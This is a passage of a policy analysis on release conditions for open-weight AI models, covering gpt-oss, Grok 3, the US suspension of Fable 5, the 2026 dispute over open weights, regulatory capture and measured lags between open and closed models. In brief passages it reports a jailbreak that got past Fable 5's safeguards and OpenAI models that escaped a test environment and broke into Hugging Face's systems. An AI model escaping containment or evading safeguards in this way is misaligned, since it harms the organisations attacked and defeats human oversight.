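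The models OpenAI used for comparison changed during testing, and the change favored release. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek's model, then added Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking when Moonshot and Alibaba released them. It found that these models had advanced far enough that gpt-oss would not significantly raise the level of open models in biology. Under a marginal-risk standard like this, better models from other developers make release easier because each one reduces what a further release can add, whereas under a readiness condition with a moving bar, better models make release harder.

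The main weakness of the marginal-risk standard is that small increases in risk add up. Suppose, for illustration, that each new open model scores 3 points higher than the previous best on a test of dangerous ability. No single release adds much, but after ten releases open models score 30 points higher. Wallace and colleagues themselves warn of this and say that developers should also look at absolute risk. OpenAI's first question, about High capability, addresses absolute risk.

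In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent, a closed product, as High in biology, and Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models could reach that level if progress continued. They thought that continuing to release open models safely would require better ways to stop users from retraining them for harm, as well as a more resilient society. The gpt-oss release therefore shows how OpenAI handles an open model below its High threshold, but not what it would do with one above it.

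### Grok 3 and a promise with a date

On 23 or 24 August 2025, xAI published the weights of Grok 2.5, which Musk called the company's best model of the previous year. The Daily Star's *Musk says xAI open sources Grok 2.5, promises Grok 3* (2025) quotes him as adding, "Grok 3 will be made open source in about 6 months," which would have been late February 2026. The plan was consistent with xAI's release of the original Grok-1 in 2024, which also came once a newer model was in use.

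As the six months ran out, someone on X asked Musk whether Grok 3 would be openly available, and he replied "Yes". TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026) reported this as confirmation of the earlier pledge. LatestLY's *Grok 3 Model To Be Open Sourced by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026) said the release would come soon, but neither article gave a date.

In July 2026 xAI published the code of Grok Build, a programming tool. *xai-org/grok-build, now open source* (Willison, 2026) explains that this came hours after an outcry over the tool uploading users' whole directories to the company's servers. The code let people see what the tool did, but xAI did not release the model with it. By late 2026 xAI still appeared to have published weights only for Grok-1 and the Grok 2 generation. The promise was about nine months overdue and looks broken, though Musk could still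 fulfil it late.

Grok 3 is the only model here whose developer set a date for publishing the weights and missed it by a long way. But Musk's promise contained no condition about safety or society's defences, so the delay didn't involve changing any safety criteria, as critics of indefinite deferral predict. It fits the simpler problem that a model stays private if nobody acts. Musk could miss his date without giving a reason, and delay would have been even easier for a developer who had promised to publish "when defences are ready", since that promise sets no date.

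### What governments have done

NTIA's review of open weights drew 332 public comments. Its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (July 2024), concluded that the evidence did not show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. Like OpenAI a year later, the agency looked at marginal risk. It advised the government to collect evidence, develop indicators and thresholds, measure how far open models lagged behind closed ones, and be ready to restrict access if the risks grew.

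NTIA's approach was the reverse of a readiness condition. Developers could publish weights until someone showed that a model was too dangerous, so a slow or distracted government would leave weights open. NTIA itself warned that the evidence needed to justify a restriction might appear only after developers had built or released the dangerous models. It recommended the thresholds in a report that President Biden's 2023 executive order had called for, and President Trump rescinded that order six months after the report came out.

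The US government took a closed model away from the public in June 2026. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic said it could comply only by switching the models off for everyone. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that officials had already tried and failed to persuade the company to pause the release. Amazon apparently prompted the order by reporting a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards that might have let unapproved people use its hacking abilities.

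An official told the news site Axios that the model had to remain locked down until the government's national security apparatus was "hardened", which might take a few weeks. This is the clearest example of a readiness condition in this record, but no one published a definition of "hardened". Transformer calls the decision arbitrary because it wasn't based on a formal testing process or an agreed threshold for what makes a model too dangerous. The government had also been quarrelling with Anthropic for months over military use of its models, so it was hard to tell how far safety was the motive.

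Even so, the suspension, imposed without warning and with a vague condition for lifting it, lasted only about 18 days, roughly what the official had predicted. Circumstances favoured a quick end, though, because Anthropic had paying customers who could complain about losing a service overnight, and the government could let the model back online knowing that it could switch it off again. With open weights, the people who would benefit have never had the model, and a release cannot be reversed. An official willing to restore Fable 5 after 18 days might have been much slower to approve publishing its weights.

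Two months later the government finished, but did not publish, a voluntary scheme for reviewing models' hacking abilities before release. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* reported, from the few details that leaked, that the scheme covers only closed "state-of-the-art" models that pose a national security risk, and leaves out open-weight ones. The White House has not explained the exclusion. Tech Brew suggests that reviewing open models would achieve little, since anyone can strip out their safeguards, and that the administration wants more American open models to compete with China's.

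MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, attributes the exclusion of open-weight models from the review partly to a campaign by the chipmaker Nvidia and a new group called the Little Tech Association, while officials were suggesting restrictions on Chinese open models. He agrees with the campaign that banning open models would be a terrible idea but sees no reason to exempt them from testing. Meta had kept its model Muse Spark 1.1 closed and planned to publish the weights of version 1.2. He thinks it makes no sense for version 1.2 to avoid the scrutiny applied to version 1.1 because Meta decided to publish its weights.

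If the leaks are accurate, the American review is not holding back any open-weight model, and a developer could avoid it by publishing its weights. This is evidence against the idea that governments will drift towards permanent restriction, but it is weak because officials can change an unpublished policy without telling anyone. MacCarthy calls the scheme "voluntary in name only", since any company that refuses to cooperate risks export controls. With the Fable 5 order, the government had shown that it could impose such controls in an evening.

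### The models nobody offered

We know about these cases because someone announced a release, began one or interrupted one. Most announced delays end in release, unsurprisingly, because a developer who announces a delay has usually already decided to publish and would be embarrassed to break the promise. Most closed models never had a release date, so if their developers are keeping them private until some unstated condition is met, there is no record of it.

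GPT-3 shows why this question is hard to answer. OpenAI built it in 2020, a year after GPT-2, and sold access through an online service instead of releasing the weights. In a later comment to NTIA, OpenAI (2024) explained that selling access would pay for research and would be safer, because the company could still respond to misuse. Since both reasons favored keeping the weights private, outsiders can't tell which one was decisive, or whether OpenAI would have released them if society had been better prepared.

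OpenAI's safety reason for withholding GPT-3's weights also had no end date, since a company always has more control over a closed model than over an open one. In 2025 OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss, a far more capable model, but it apparently still hasn't released GPT-3's. Whatever danger GPT-3 posed in 2020, releasing it now would add almost none. If OpenAI first withheld it for safety, something else is keeping it private today, perhaps commercial or legal caution, or perhaps just that nobody has a reason to release it.

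This makes the critics' worry hard to test. If every closed model counts as a deferred release, every company that prefers to sell access confirms the worry, and no evidence could count against it. If only announced delays count, the worry looks mostly unfounded, but only because that count leaves out the developers most likely to refuse forever. For a fair test, a developer or government would have to define readiness in advance and promise release once it was reached. If defenders then met the condition and the weights stayed private, that would be evidence for the critics' worry. None of the five cases had such a condition, so none of them can test it.

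The published models were also fairly weak. OpenAI found no strong evidence that anyone had misused GPT-2, and it judged that gpt-oss fell short of its High capability threshold even after its own staff had tried to make the model dangerous. The pressure to wait should be greatest when a model crosses such a threshold and its developer still wants to publish it. In its March 2024 comment, OpenAI said that if a future model posed severe risks, making an open release safer might depend on "increasing the resilience of the external environment". Its examples were early access for companies that run critical infrastructure, better DNA screening and better detection of disease outbreaks. It compared this to security researchers briefly keeping a software flaw secret while the maker repairs it. It did not say how much resilience would be enough, or who would decide.

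## Do established developers gain when the criteria move?

OpenAI and Anthropic earn their money largely by selling access to closed models, which nobody outside the company can download. A good open-weight model lets some of their customers do the same work on their own machines or rent the model from the cheapest host. Any rule that keeps such models off the market therefore helps the sellers of closed ones, whatever its authors intended. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry turns rules meant to protect the public into rules that protect its own profits, and critics suspect established developers of doing this with AI safety.

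Part of the suspicion arises because only a few companies have built models at the frontier, so officials who want to know which abilities are dangerous have to ask companies with a stake in the answer. Testing could also burden smaller developers more. If it cost every developer $20 million a year, an illustrative figure, that would be about 0.03% of Anthropic's revenue, which was running at about $65 billion a year in August 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*), but half the revenue of a rival making $40 million a year. And while an open-weight release waits for society to be ready, incumbents can keep selling closed models to customers who would have switched to the open one.

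None of this requires bad faith. Someone who works on safety at a closed company can sincerely believe that open weights are dangerous, and may find this easier to believe because acting on it doesn't hurt the company.

### The dispute of July 2026

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Trump administration officials considered restricting Chinese open-weight models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reported that the two companies, though fierce competitors, were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models, and that closed developers stood to benefit from extra scrutiny of them. OpenAI said it supported open source within a national framework, but had not explained how that would work.

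David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, had been making the capture charge since at least October 2025. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) quotes him as accusing Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy". Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, found this "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. In August 2026 Sacks also objected on practical grounds, writing that an AI regulator would be a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices that license American drivers, and that models would queue for approval while China's developers carried on.

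On 24 July Nvidia published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), with 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face. The signatories argued that open weights lower costs, free customers from dependence on one supplier and let defenders study and adapt the models they use. They accepted that modified copies are hard to trace or reverse, but asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions". Microsoft's copy listed more than 270 signatories by 3 August.

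OpenAI was one of them. It and Google did not sign the letter at first but did so over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Their signatures are weak evidence against the simplest version of the capture charge, in which the closed companies act together to shut out open models, because signing committed nobody to publish anything. Shivam notes in *Open AI models gain industry support, but security commitments diverge* that neither company joined the alliance Nvidia launched three days later, whose members contribute security tools and research.

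OpenAI may also have had a selfish reason to sign. It had to work closely with the government before launching GPT-5.6 Sol in June, a few weeks after officials forced Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) suggests that OpenAI was worried about officials dictating which models anyone may offer. Established developers can also lose from a licensing system if they have to wait for approval like everyone else.

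Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights. He admitted that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would protect companies like his from competition, but said this had never been his goal and would do nothing about criminals. He asked instead for tighter controls on chip sales to China, a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation (training a model on the outputs of a better one), and mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models before release. The tests would cover cyber, biological and alignment risks in both open and closed models. He also rejected the signatories' claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, citing biology in particular, and wanted testing to settle the question.

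A rule that applies to every developer can still affect open and closed developers differently. If a test shows that a model can break into hospital networks, a closed developer can add filters, monitor users, check their identities and still sell the model. An open developer has few protections that would still work after someone downloads the model. Amodei could fairly answer that the results differ because the dangers differ. The rule would become a form of capture if the pass mark required protections that only a hosted service can provide in cases where weaker ones would be enough. Much therefore depends on the pass mark, but Amodei doesn't propose one in his reply or say what should happen to a model that fails.

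In August Amodei said that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. Kahn reports that many of the rules the company has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low training costs, or apply only to the most advanced models. These exemptions help start-ups but do much less for Meta, Moonshot or Alibaba, whose best open models compete most directly with Anthropic's and would be capable enough to need testing. *Don’t close the doors on open-weight AI*, an editorial in Hindustan Times, similarly argues that all three of Amodei's remedies favour whoever already owns the computing power.

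Some evidence points the other way. Anthropic endorsed a version of a Massachusetts bill that would have required independent tests for catastrophic risk every six months, public reports, and penalties for noncompliance. OpenAI endorsed a version without those provisions. A company that only wanted to avoid regulation would not support giving the state attorney general the power to sue it. Still, a rich company might accept a cost that hurts its rivals more, so Anthropic's endorsement doesn't rule out a competitive motive.

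Kahn thinks Sacks's argument would also count against regulating restaurants. Big chains probably find it easier to comply with San Francisco's food safety rules, but the city still has more than 3,000 restaurants and diners are better off with the rules. This is a reasonable defence of testing, but it works less well for readiness conditions. A restaurant owner can pass an inspection by cleaning the kitchen, whereas readiness conditions depend on other people's defences, which a developer can't fix.

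### What the signatories earn

The companies that defended open weights had money at stake too. Every capable open model creates more customers for Nvidia's chips. Forlini adds that OpenAI and Anthropic, both large Nvidia customers, want to rely on it less, partly by building their own chips, so users of open models could become more important to Nvidia over time. Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent out computers on which customers run open models, and smaller signatories such as Together AI specialise in hosting them.

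Other signatories buy AI instead of selling it. Replit, which makes software for building apps, uses other companies' models, and its president told Forlini that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure". Meta earns money from advertising, so it could give away models that undercut closed rivals at little cost. Some signatories were also inconsistent. The letter defends distillation as a normal technique, yet OpenAI has accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of distilling its models in breach of its terms. Sacks is a venture capitalist. He and his firm say they have sold much of their AI investment, but Gizmodo notes that questions about his position have continued.

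According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), how a company makes money can help predict its position on open weights. But closed developers wouldn't necessarily gain from restrictions. Axios suggests that restrictions could raise the cost of AI and limit its adoption, which might also reduce the leading companies' margins.

Both sides have an interest in the outcome, so motives can't show which is right, but the better arguments can be checked without considering motives. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Closed AI services blocked parts of Hugging Face's investigation because they could not tell investigators from attackers, and the company reportedly used the open model GLM 5.2 to analyse more than 17,000 actions. This supports the signatories' claim that defenders sometimes need open models, regardless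 of Nvidia's interest in selling chips, but it doesn't show that defenders gain more from open models than attackers do.

The signatories also wanted protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". A company that profits from open models could abuse this standard by always asking for better proof of harm before a restriction, just as someone could abuse a readiness condition by always asking for better defences before a release.

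### Criteria that have moved

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets its capability thresholds, on 15 April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk. Under the revision, it can release a model with High capability if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

This was a smaller change than it sounds, because the old rating described a model with its safeguards already in place. OpenAI used to produce that rating by repeating its tests of dangerous abilities on the safeguarded model. It came to think this method was flawed, and its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls for separate reports on what a model can do and on how well the safeguards work. That tightened some requirements, but other changes loosened the framework. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk,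 partly because it thought many of the problems needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level". A supporter of readiness conditions might instead have made release wait for those solutions. A new clause also let OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable ones.

The revised rules suit a closed developer much better than an open one. Most of the safeguards OpenAI lists against malicious users, such as monitoring, account bans and identity checks, require keeping control of the model. Removing dangerous knowledge from the model or its training data is one of the few that could still work after the weights are published. OpenAI also calls for testing with fine-tuning if it plans to release the weights. It therefore has several ways to sell a High model but very few ways to publish one. The rules apply only to OpenAI, but they would affect every developer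 if a government copied them into law.

Critics have also accused OpenAI of reinterpreting the rules. In February 2026 OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model that the company treated as High in cybersecurity. Safety experts told Fortune that OpenAI had failed to add the protections against misaligned behaviour that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that these were required only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" an ability to act independently for long periods, and that the model had not shown this ability. The framework uses that phrase when it describes the risk, but its list of required safeguards does not include the condition, so both readings are possible. Fortune (2026) returned to the dispute after the Hugging Face break-in, because the models involved had reportedly worked on their own for days.

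In 2025 OpenAI had also said that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, the highest level. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), it was still rewriting the framework in August 2026, although it had paused some training and research while it added safeguards. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra was Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI released the model two days later, with protections that its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly strengthened. The company appears not to have published a new framework by late November.

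Meta has changed course twice. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay in favour of open source AI, noting that selling access to models was not Meta's business. A year later he wrote that the company would need to be careful about what it open sourced, because superintelligence would raise new safety concerns. Meta released its next major model, Muse Spark, as a closed model in April 2026. Business Standard's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* gives a more commercial explanation, that the poor reception of the open-weight Llama 4 had forced a change of strategy.

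On 10 August 2026 Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a model small enough to run on a laptop, and said that those of the much stronger Muse Spark 1.2 would follow within weeks. Financial Express' *Meta launches AI model that runs on your PC* explains that Meta had distilled Glimmer from the larger Muse Spark 1.2, which was still closed. In an essay, Zuckerberg argued that concentrating control of advanced AI in a few companies or governments was dangerous. Chan (2026), in *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*, reads part of the essay as a possible dig at OpenAI and Anthropic. Zuckerberg also wanted looser rules on training data and distillation, which would help Meta.

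Meta's caution in 2025 seems not to have been only about danger, since it eased as models became more capable instead of growing. Meta could argue that strong Chinese open models had reduced the marginal risk of its own releases, but the reasons it emphasised in August were competition with China and the distribution of power.

### Four questions to ask about a change

A developer or regulator who never changed its criteria would be ignoring evidence, so the fact that criteria moved proves little. Four questions help to separate learning from moving the goalposts:

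1. Did the authors announce the change before or after the model in question met the old criteria? A change that comes afterwards deserves more suspicion, because the authors already know whom it will help.
2. Does the change rest on new evidence that outsiders can check? "We have learned more" isn't enough.
3. Does it bind its authors too, and at a comparable cost?
4. Who approved it, and would they have gained or lost from a different decision?

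| Change | Effect on release | Before or after? | New evidence? | Binds its author? | Who approves? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2025 revision | Mostly looser | About three months before its first High model | Mostly its own experience | Yes | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's 2026 reading of its cyber rule | Looser | After | Disputed | Yes | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's rewrite of its framework | Not yet known | After | Yes, the Hugging Face break-in and tests of Astra | Yes | OpenAI |
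| Meta closing Muse Spark | Tighter | No published bar to meet | Mainly commercial | Yes | Meta |
| Meta's return to open weights | Looser | Before the release of Muse Spark 1.2's weights | Little | Yes | Meta |
| Anthropic's proposed testing | Tighter | After capable open models were public | Tests would supply it | Yes, but closed models could pass more easily | A government |

OpenAI announced its revision three months before it treated ChatGPT Agent as High, but in the same document it wrote that it was "on the cusp" of systems that could create meaningful risk. A developer sees its own test results long before anyone else does, so the fairer question is whether it changed the rules before it could foresee the result. A late change isn't always a bad sign. OpenAI added stronger rival models to its comparison while it was still testing gpt-oss, but anyone could download those models and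 check the comparison.

A company's policy automatically binds the company itself, so the third question is of little use for assessing OpenAI or Meta. It is more useful for laws and industry norms. Anthropic's proposal does fairly well on this question because Anthropic would have to test its own models, but the proposal's neutrality depends on the pass mark.

OpenAI's reading of its cyber rule looks most like a case of changing the criteria late. The company settled on a lenient interpretation after the model had reached the threshold, and it judged the case itself. But that interpretation made release easier, as did most of the company's 2025 changes. None of these cases shows an incumbent raising a safety standard just as an open-weight model was about to meet it, which is the most serious form of the capture charge. There is better evidence that closed developers gain a subtler advantage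 by writing flexible rules for their own products and relying on safeguards that open developers can't use.

No outsider had to approve the changes that OpenAI and Meta made. Zuckerberg has promised to let Meta's independent directors approve its safety criteria for releasing models, according to The Straits Times' *Meta launches new AI model as CEO Mark Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026). That would be an improvement, although he controls most of the votes that elect them. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the chief executive decides, a board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. Under OpenAI's framework, the advisory group cannot "filibuster", so the chief executive can go ahead without it, and a reviewer who never answers can't hold up OpenAI's products. An open-weight developer subject to a readiness condition would have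 no such protection unless the rule included it.

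## What does a release condition achieve if developers abroad publish anyway?

A readiness condition binds only developers that accept it or that a government can force to comply. It does not restrain a fast follower outside those groups, meaning a developer that matches the leading models some months later and often publishes the weights. The strongest fast followers are currently the Chinese companies Moonshot AI, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Once one of them publishes a model as capable as the one an American company is withholding, attackers can use that model instead. How much a condition protects people therefore depends heavily on the follower lag, the time between a leading closed model and the first open-weight model of similar ability.

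### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, found that the best open-weight models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months between January and late May 2026, slightly more than the three months it had measured up to October 2025. It combines results from many benchmarks into one score for each model. For each day in the period, it took the best open-weight model then available and measured the time since the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from resampled results and treated an open model as level with a closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations.

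This test is generous to open models. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score outright, the average lag rose to six months. In Epoch's table, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 in November 2025. The two probably count as level on the looser test, but on the stricter one Kimi K2.6 was already five months behind at release.

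Even six months may be too low an estimate of the gap. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them harder to the public ones. It also notes that closed developers don't always release their best models. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models?*, finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

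The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), saw something similar when it tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026. On a public set of programming problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 87%. On an unpublished test that CAISI wrote itself, in which models rewrite a tool in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model's general ability as about equal to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. That spring, CAISI had placed another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4, about eight months behind the US frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

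*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), is the main measurement for hacking. It puts the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, ranging from ones that suit a data analyst with no security training to ones that need an expert, with five attempts allowed at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well on these as the best closed models from four months earlier. The higher figure comes from simulated networks, including "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on about 20 machines that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it.

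AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations, and none include defenders who fight back. AISI also made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so it may have slightly underestimated them. In October, Epoch AI published its own estimate for hacking in *Open-weight models*, a lag of six to seven months based on Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3.

All these figures give the age of the closed model that today's best open model can match, but a developer considering withholding a model needs to know how long others will take to match that one. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) draws this distinction with GLM-5.2, which scored 51 on a widely used index. That was level with a closed model only 3.4 months older, but the best closed model at the time scored 60, and the 3.4-month gap doesn't show when an open model would reach that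 score. AISI likewise warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will reproduce the large jumps in hacking ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

### Twelve months of waiting, four of protection

If a company withholds a model's weights for twelve months and a follower publishes an equivalent model after four, the hold protects people for the first four months, when nobody can download anything as capable. For the remaining eight, anyone who wants that ability can download the follower's model, and the hold only removes one supplier.

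In general, a hold protects only until it ends or a follower publishes a comparable model, whichever comes first. Extending the hold from 12 months to 24 would add no protection here and would remove the supplier for another year. The American framework for DNA screening took 18 months to arrive. A developer who waited for it with a follower four months behind would have spent the last 14 months holding back something the public could already get elsewhere.

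| Measurement of the lag | Lag in months | Months in which a 12-month hold protects | Months in which it only removes a supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general ability | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Epoch AI, general ability, stricter test | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| CAISI on DeepSeek V4, from Digital Watch | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| AISI, hacking | 4 to 7 | 4 to 7 | 5 to 8 |
| Epoch AI, hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 | 6 to 7 | 5 to 6 |

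The months gained by withholding a model help only if defenders use them to prepare. Toner's adaptation buffer also depends on this. If hospitals are no better prepared when the hold ends, it has postponed the harm without reducing it. If the company sells access to the model in the meantime, attackers who get around its filters already have some of the ability to cause that harm.

Removing a supplier also has drawbacks. Customers who want open weights will take the follower's. After the Commerce Department made Anthropic switch off Fable 5 in June 2026, rivals abroad quickly presented themselves as the safer choice. Lawfare reports that the Japanese company Sakana advertised its own model as "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". The follower's model may also have weaker safeguards. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more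 detail than the American models it tested. Refusals are easy to remove, so this difference matters little against a determined attacker. But if the developer that held back had filtered dangerous biology out of its training data, the safer model would stay private while people downloaded the follower's.

Holding a model back still has some benefit after developers abroad publish theirs. A second model may be better than the first at a particular dangerous task, or cheaper to run, and attackers can combine the two. Publicly holding a model back may also persuade others to wait, as OpenAI's delay of GPT-2 did with at least one independent researcher who had reproduced it. These effects seem small compared with the difference between having no capable open model and having one.

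### Kimi K3 and what counts as a match

The arithmetic assumes that the follower's model is equivalent. Kimi K3, the strongest recent test of that assumption, is equivalent in some respects but not others.

Moonshot launched Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July 2026. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that within a day it took first place in a widely watched ranking of front-end coding (building web pages and interfaces). It displaced Fable 5, which Anthropic had released in June, so the lag on this skill was under two months. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 also beat Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in a broader ranking of text answers, at 40% less cost. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Moonshot has since published the weights under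 a licence that requires some companies selling access to the model to sign a separate agreement.

Its hacking results were much weaker. CAISI and the UK institute tested the model together before the weights came out and published preliminary results on 23 July. In one test, models tried to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%. It never achieved the most serious outcome, running the attacker's own code on the target, which the most capable American models achieved on an average of 20 flaws. In "The Last Ones" it reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, but it completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. CAISI (2026) concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if directed to and given a way in.

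Withholding a model because of its hacking ability would therefore have kept protecting people after Kimi K3 appeared, but withholding one because it wrote good web pages would not. Whether a follower has caught up depends on the ability that motivated the condition, and general rankings are a poor guide to any one ability.

A weaker model can still be dangerous, though. In late October Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned the security fixes in six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per release. If defenders aren't ready for that, withholding a model that finds even harder flaws protects them only from the danger it would add.

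CAISI and AISI also tested the American models with their outer safeguards switched off, to measure their full capabilities. Criminals use the public versions, which have the safeguards on. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from developing attacks during the tests. The weaker open model may therefore be more useful to somebody who can't get past Anthropic's or OpenAI's filters, and the true lag for that person could be close to zero or even negative.

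Some of the gap with closed models also seems to be closing. The security company Irregular has a set of long hacking scenarios on which every publicly evaluated model scored zero at the end of 2025. Closed models began to solve some of them in early 2026, and Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* finds that Kimi K3 has now done so too. The best closed models are still clearly more reliable over a long attack.

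### Where a follower's ability comes from

If followers learn partly from the leader, the leader may be able to change how far behind they are. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to improve Kimi K3. The accusation is still disputed. According to CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute*, the American companies that defended open weights in July rejected the charge that Kimi relies on stolen material.

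If Kratsios is right, a company can withhold its weights and still help its followers by selling access. Withholding weights wouldn't lengthen the lag, but limiting access or catching customers who collect outputs in bulk might. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that limits on access have already done so by accident. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests about hacking, so a model trained on Claude's answers would have few examples of them to learn from. That would explain why Kimi K3 did so well at coding and so much worse at attacks, but it is only a hypothesis. Moonshot may instead have put less effort into hacking, or lacked the computing power to match the Americans in every area.

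Besides distillation, knowledge spreads when researchers publish methods, employees change jobs, and Chinese developers learn from one another's open models. An American company that published its weights would add to that knowledge, so a hold may delay developers abroad a little longer than the simple calculation gives. If publication would have brought the next generation of open models forward by a month, the hold also delays that generation by a month.

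The protected period is more certain to end if there are several followers and they decide independently. If four developers each had a 50% chance of publishing a matching model within a year, there would be a 94% chance (1 − 0.5⁴) that at least one did. If all four depended on one source of outputs or one government's permission, that chance could fall to 50%.

Developers abroad sometimes hold back on their own. Abdullahi reports in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 while it completed safety work. The delay was short, since by 16 October Epoch was listing GLM-5.3 as the top open-weight model for hacking.

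### Rules that give way when a rival publishes

Some rules already account for what rivals release. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, lets the company relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the adjustment. It must also keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

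Anthropic changed its policy in the same direction in February 2026. It had previously promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, but Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy no longer promises this when the company lacks a significant lead over its competitors. The policy governs Anthropic's own closed models, not the publication of weights, but the same reasoning applies because a careful company's pause achieves little if less careful ones continue and take its place. The effect of the change depends largely on how long a lead must be to count as significant. If it meant six months, then by Epoch's four-month average even the best closed developers would lack such a lead over open models, let alone over each other.

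American export law has a much older version of the idea, known as foreign availability. A company can ask the Commerce Department to lift a national security control on a product by showing that buyers in the restricted country can already get enough of a comparable product from outside the United States to make the control ineffective. If the department agrees, it removes the control unless the president decides that this would harm national security, in which case the president must negotiate with the other supplier's government to cut off the supply. If the talks haven't succeeded within six months, the control ends, though the president can extend it to at most 18 months by certifying to Congress that the talks are making progress. In 2015 the department used this procedure to lift the control on a type of machine for etching silicon chips because a Chinese company was making comparable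 ones.

These regulations generally don't cover the publication of weights, so the procedure is a model for a release condition and not a way to obtain a release. It would fit well in one respect, because once a follower has published weights, they are clearly available abroad and can be copied without limit. The only real dispute left would be whether their quality is comparable, and bodies such as CAISI and AISI already measure that.

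In January 2025 the Biden administration built a similar test into its Framework for AI Diffusion, which controlled exports of the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. As Just Security notes, the rule deliberately left out open models. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight one. The controls would therefore have shrunk as open models improved, without anyone having to file a claim. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply with most of it, so nobody knows how officials would have judged which of two models was more powerful.

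A clause like this, applied to a readiness condition, would prevent an indefinite hold even if the bar rose faster than defences improved. If the follower publishes in month four and a reviewer takes two months to confirm the match, the company can publish its own weights in month six, whether or not the hospitals are ready and however often the definition of "adequate" has been revised. The clause also removes the months in which the hold's only effect would be to keep a supplier off the market.

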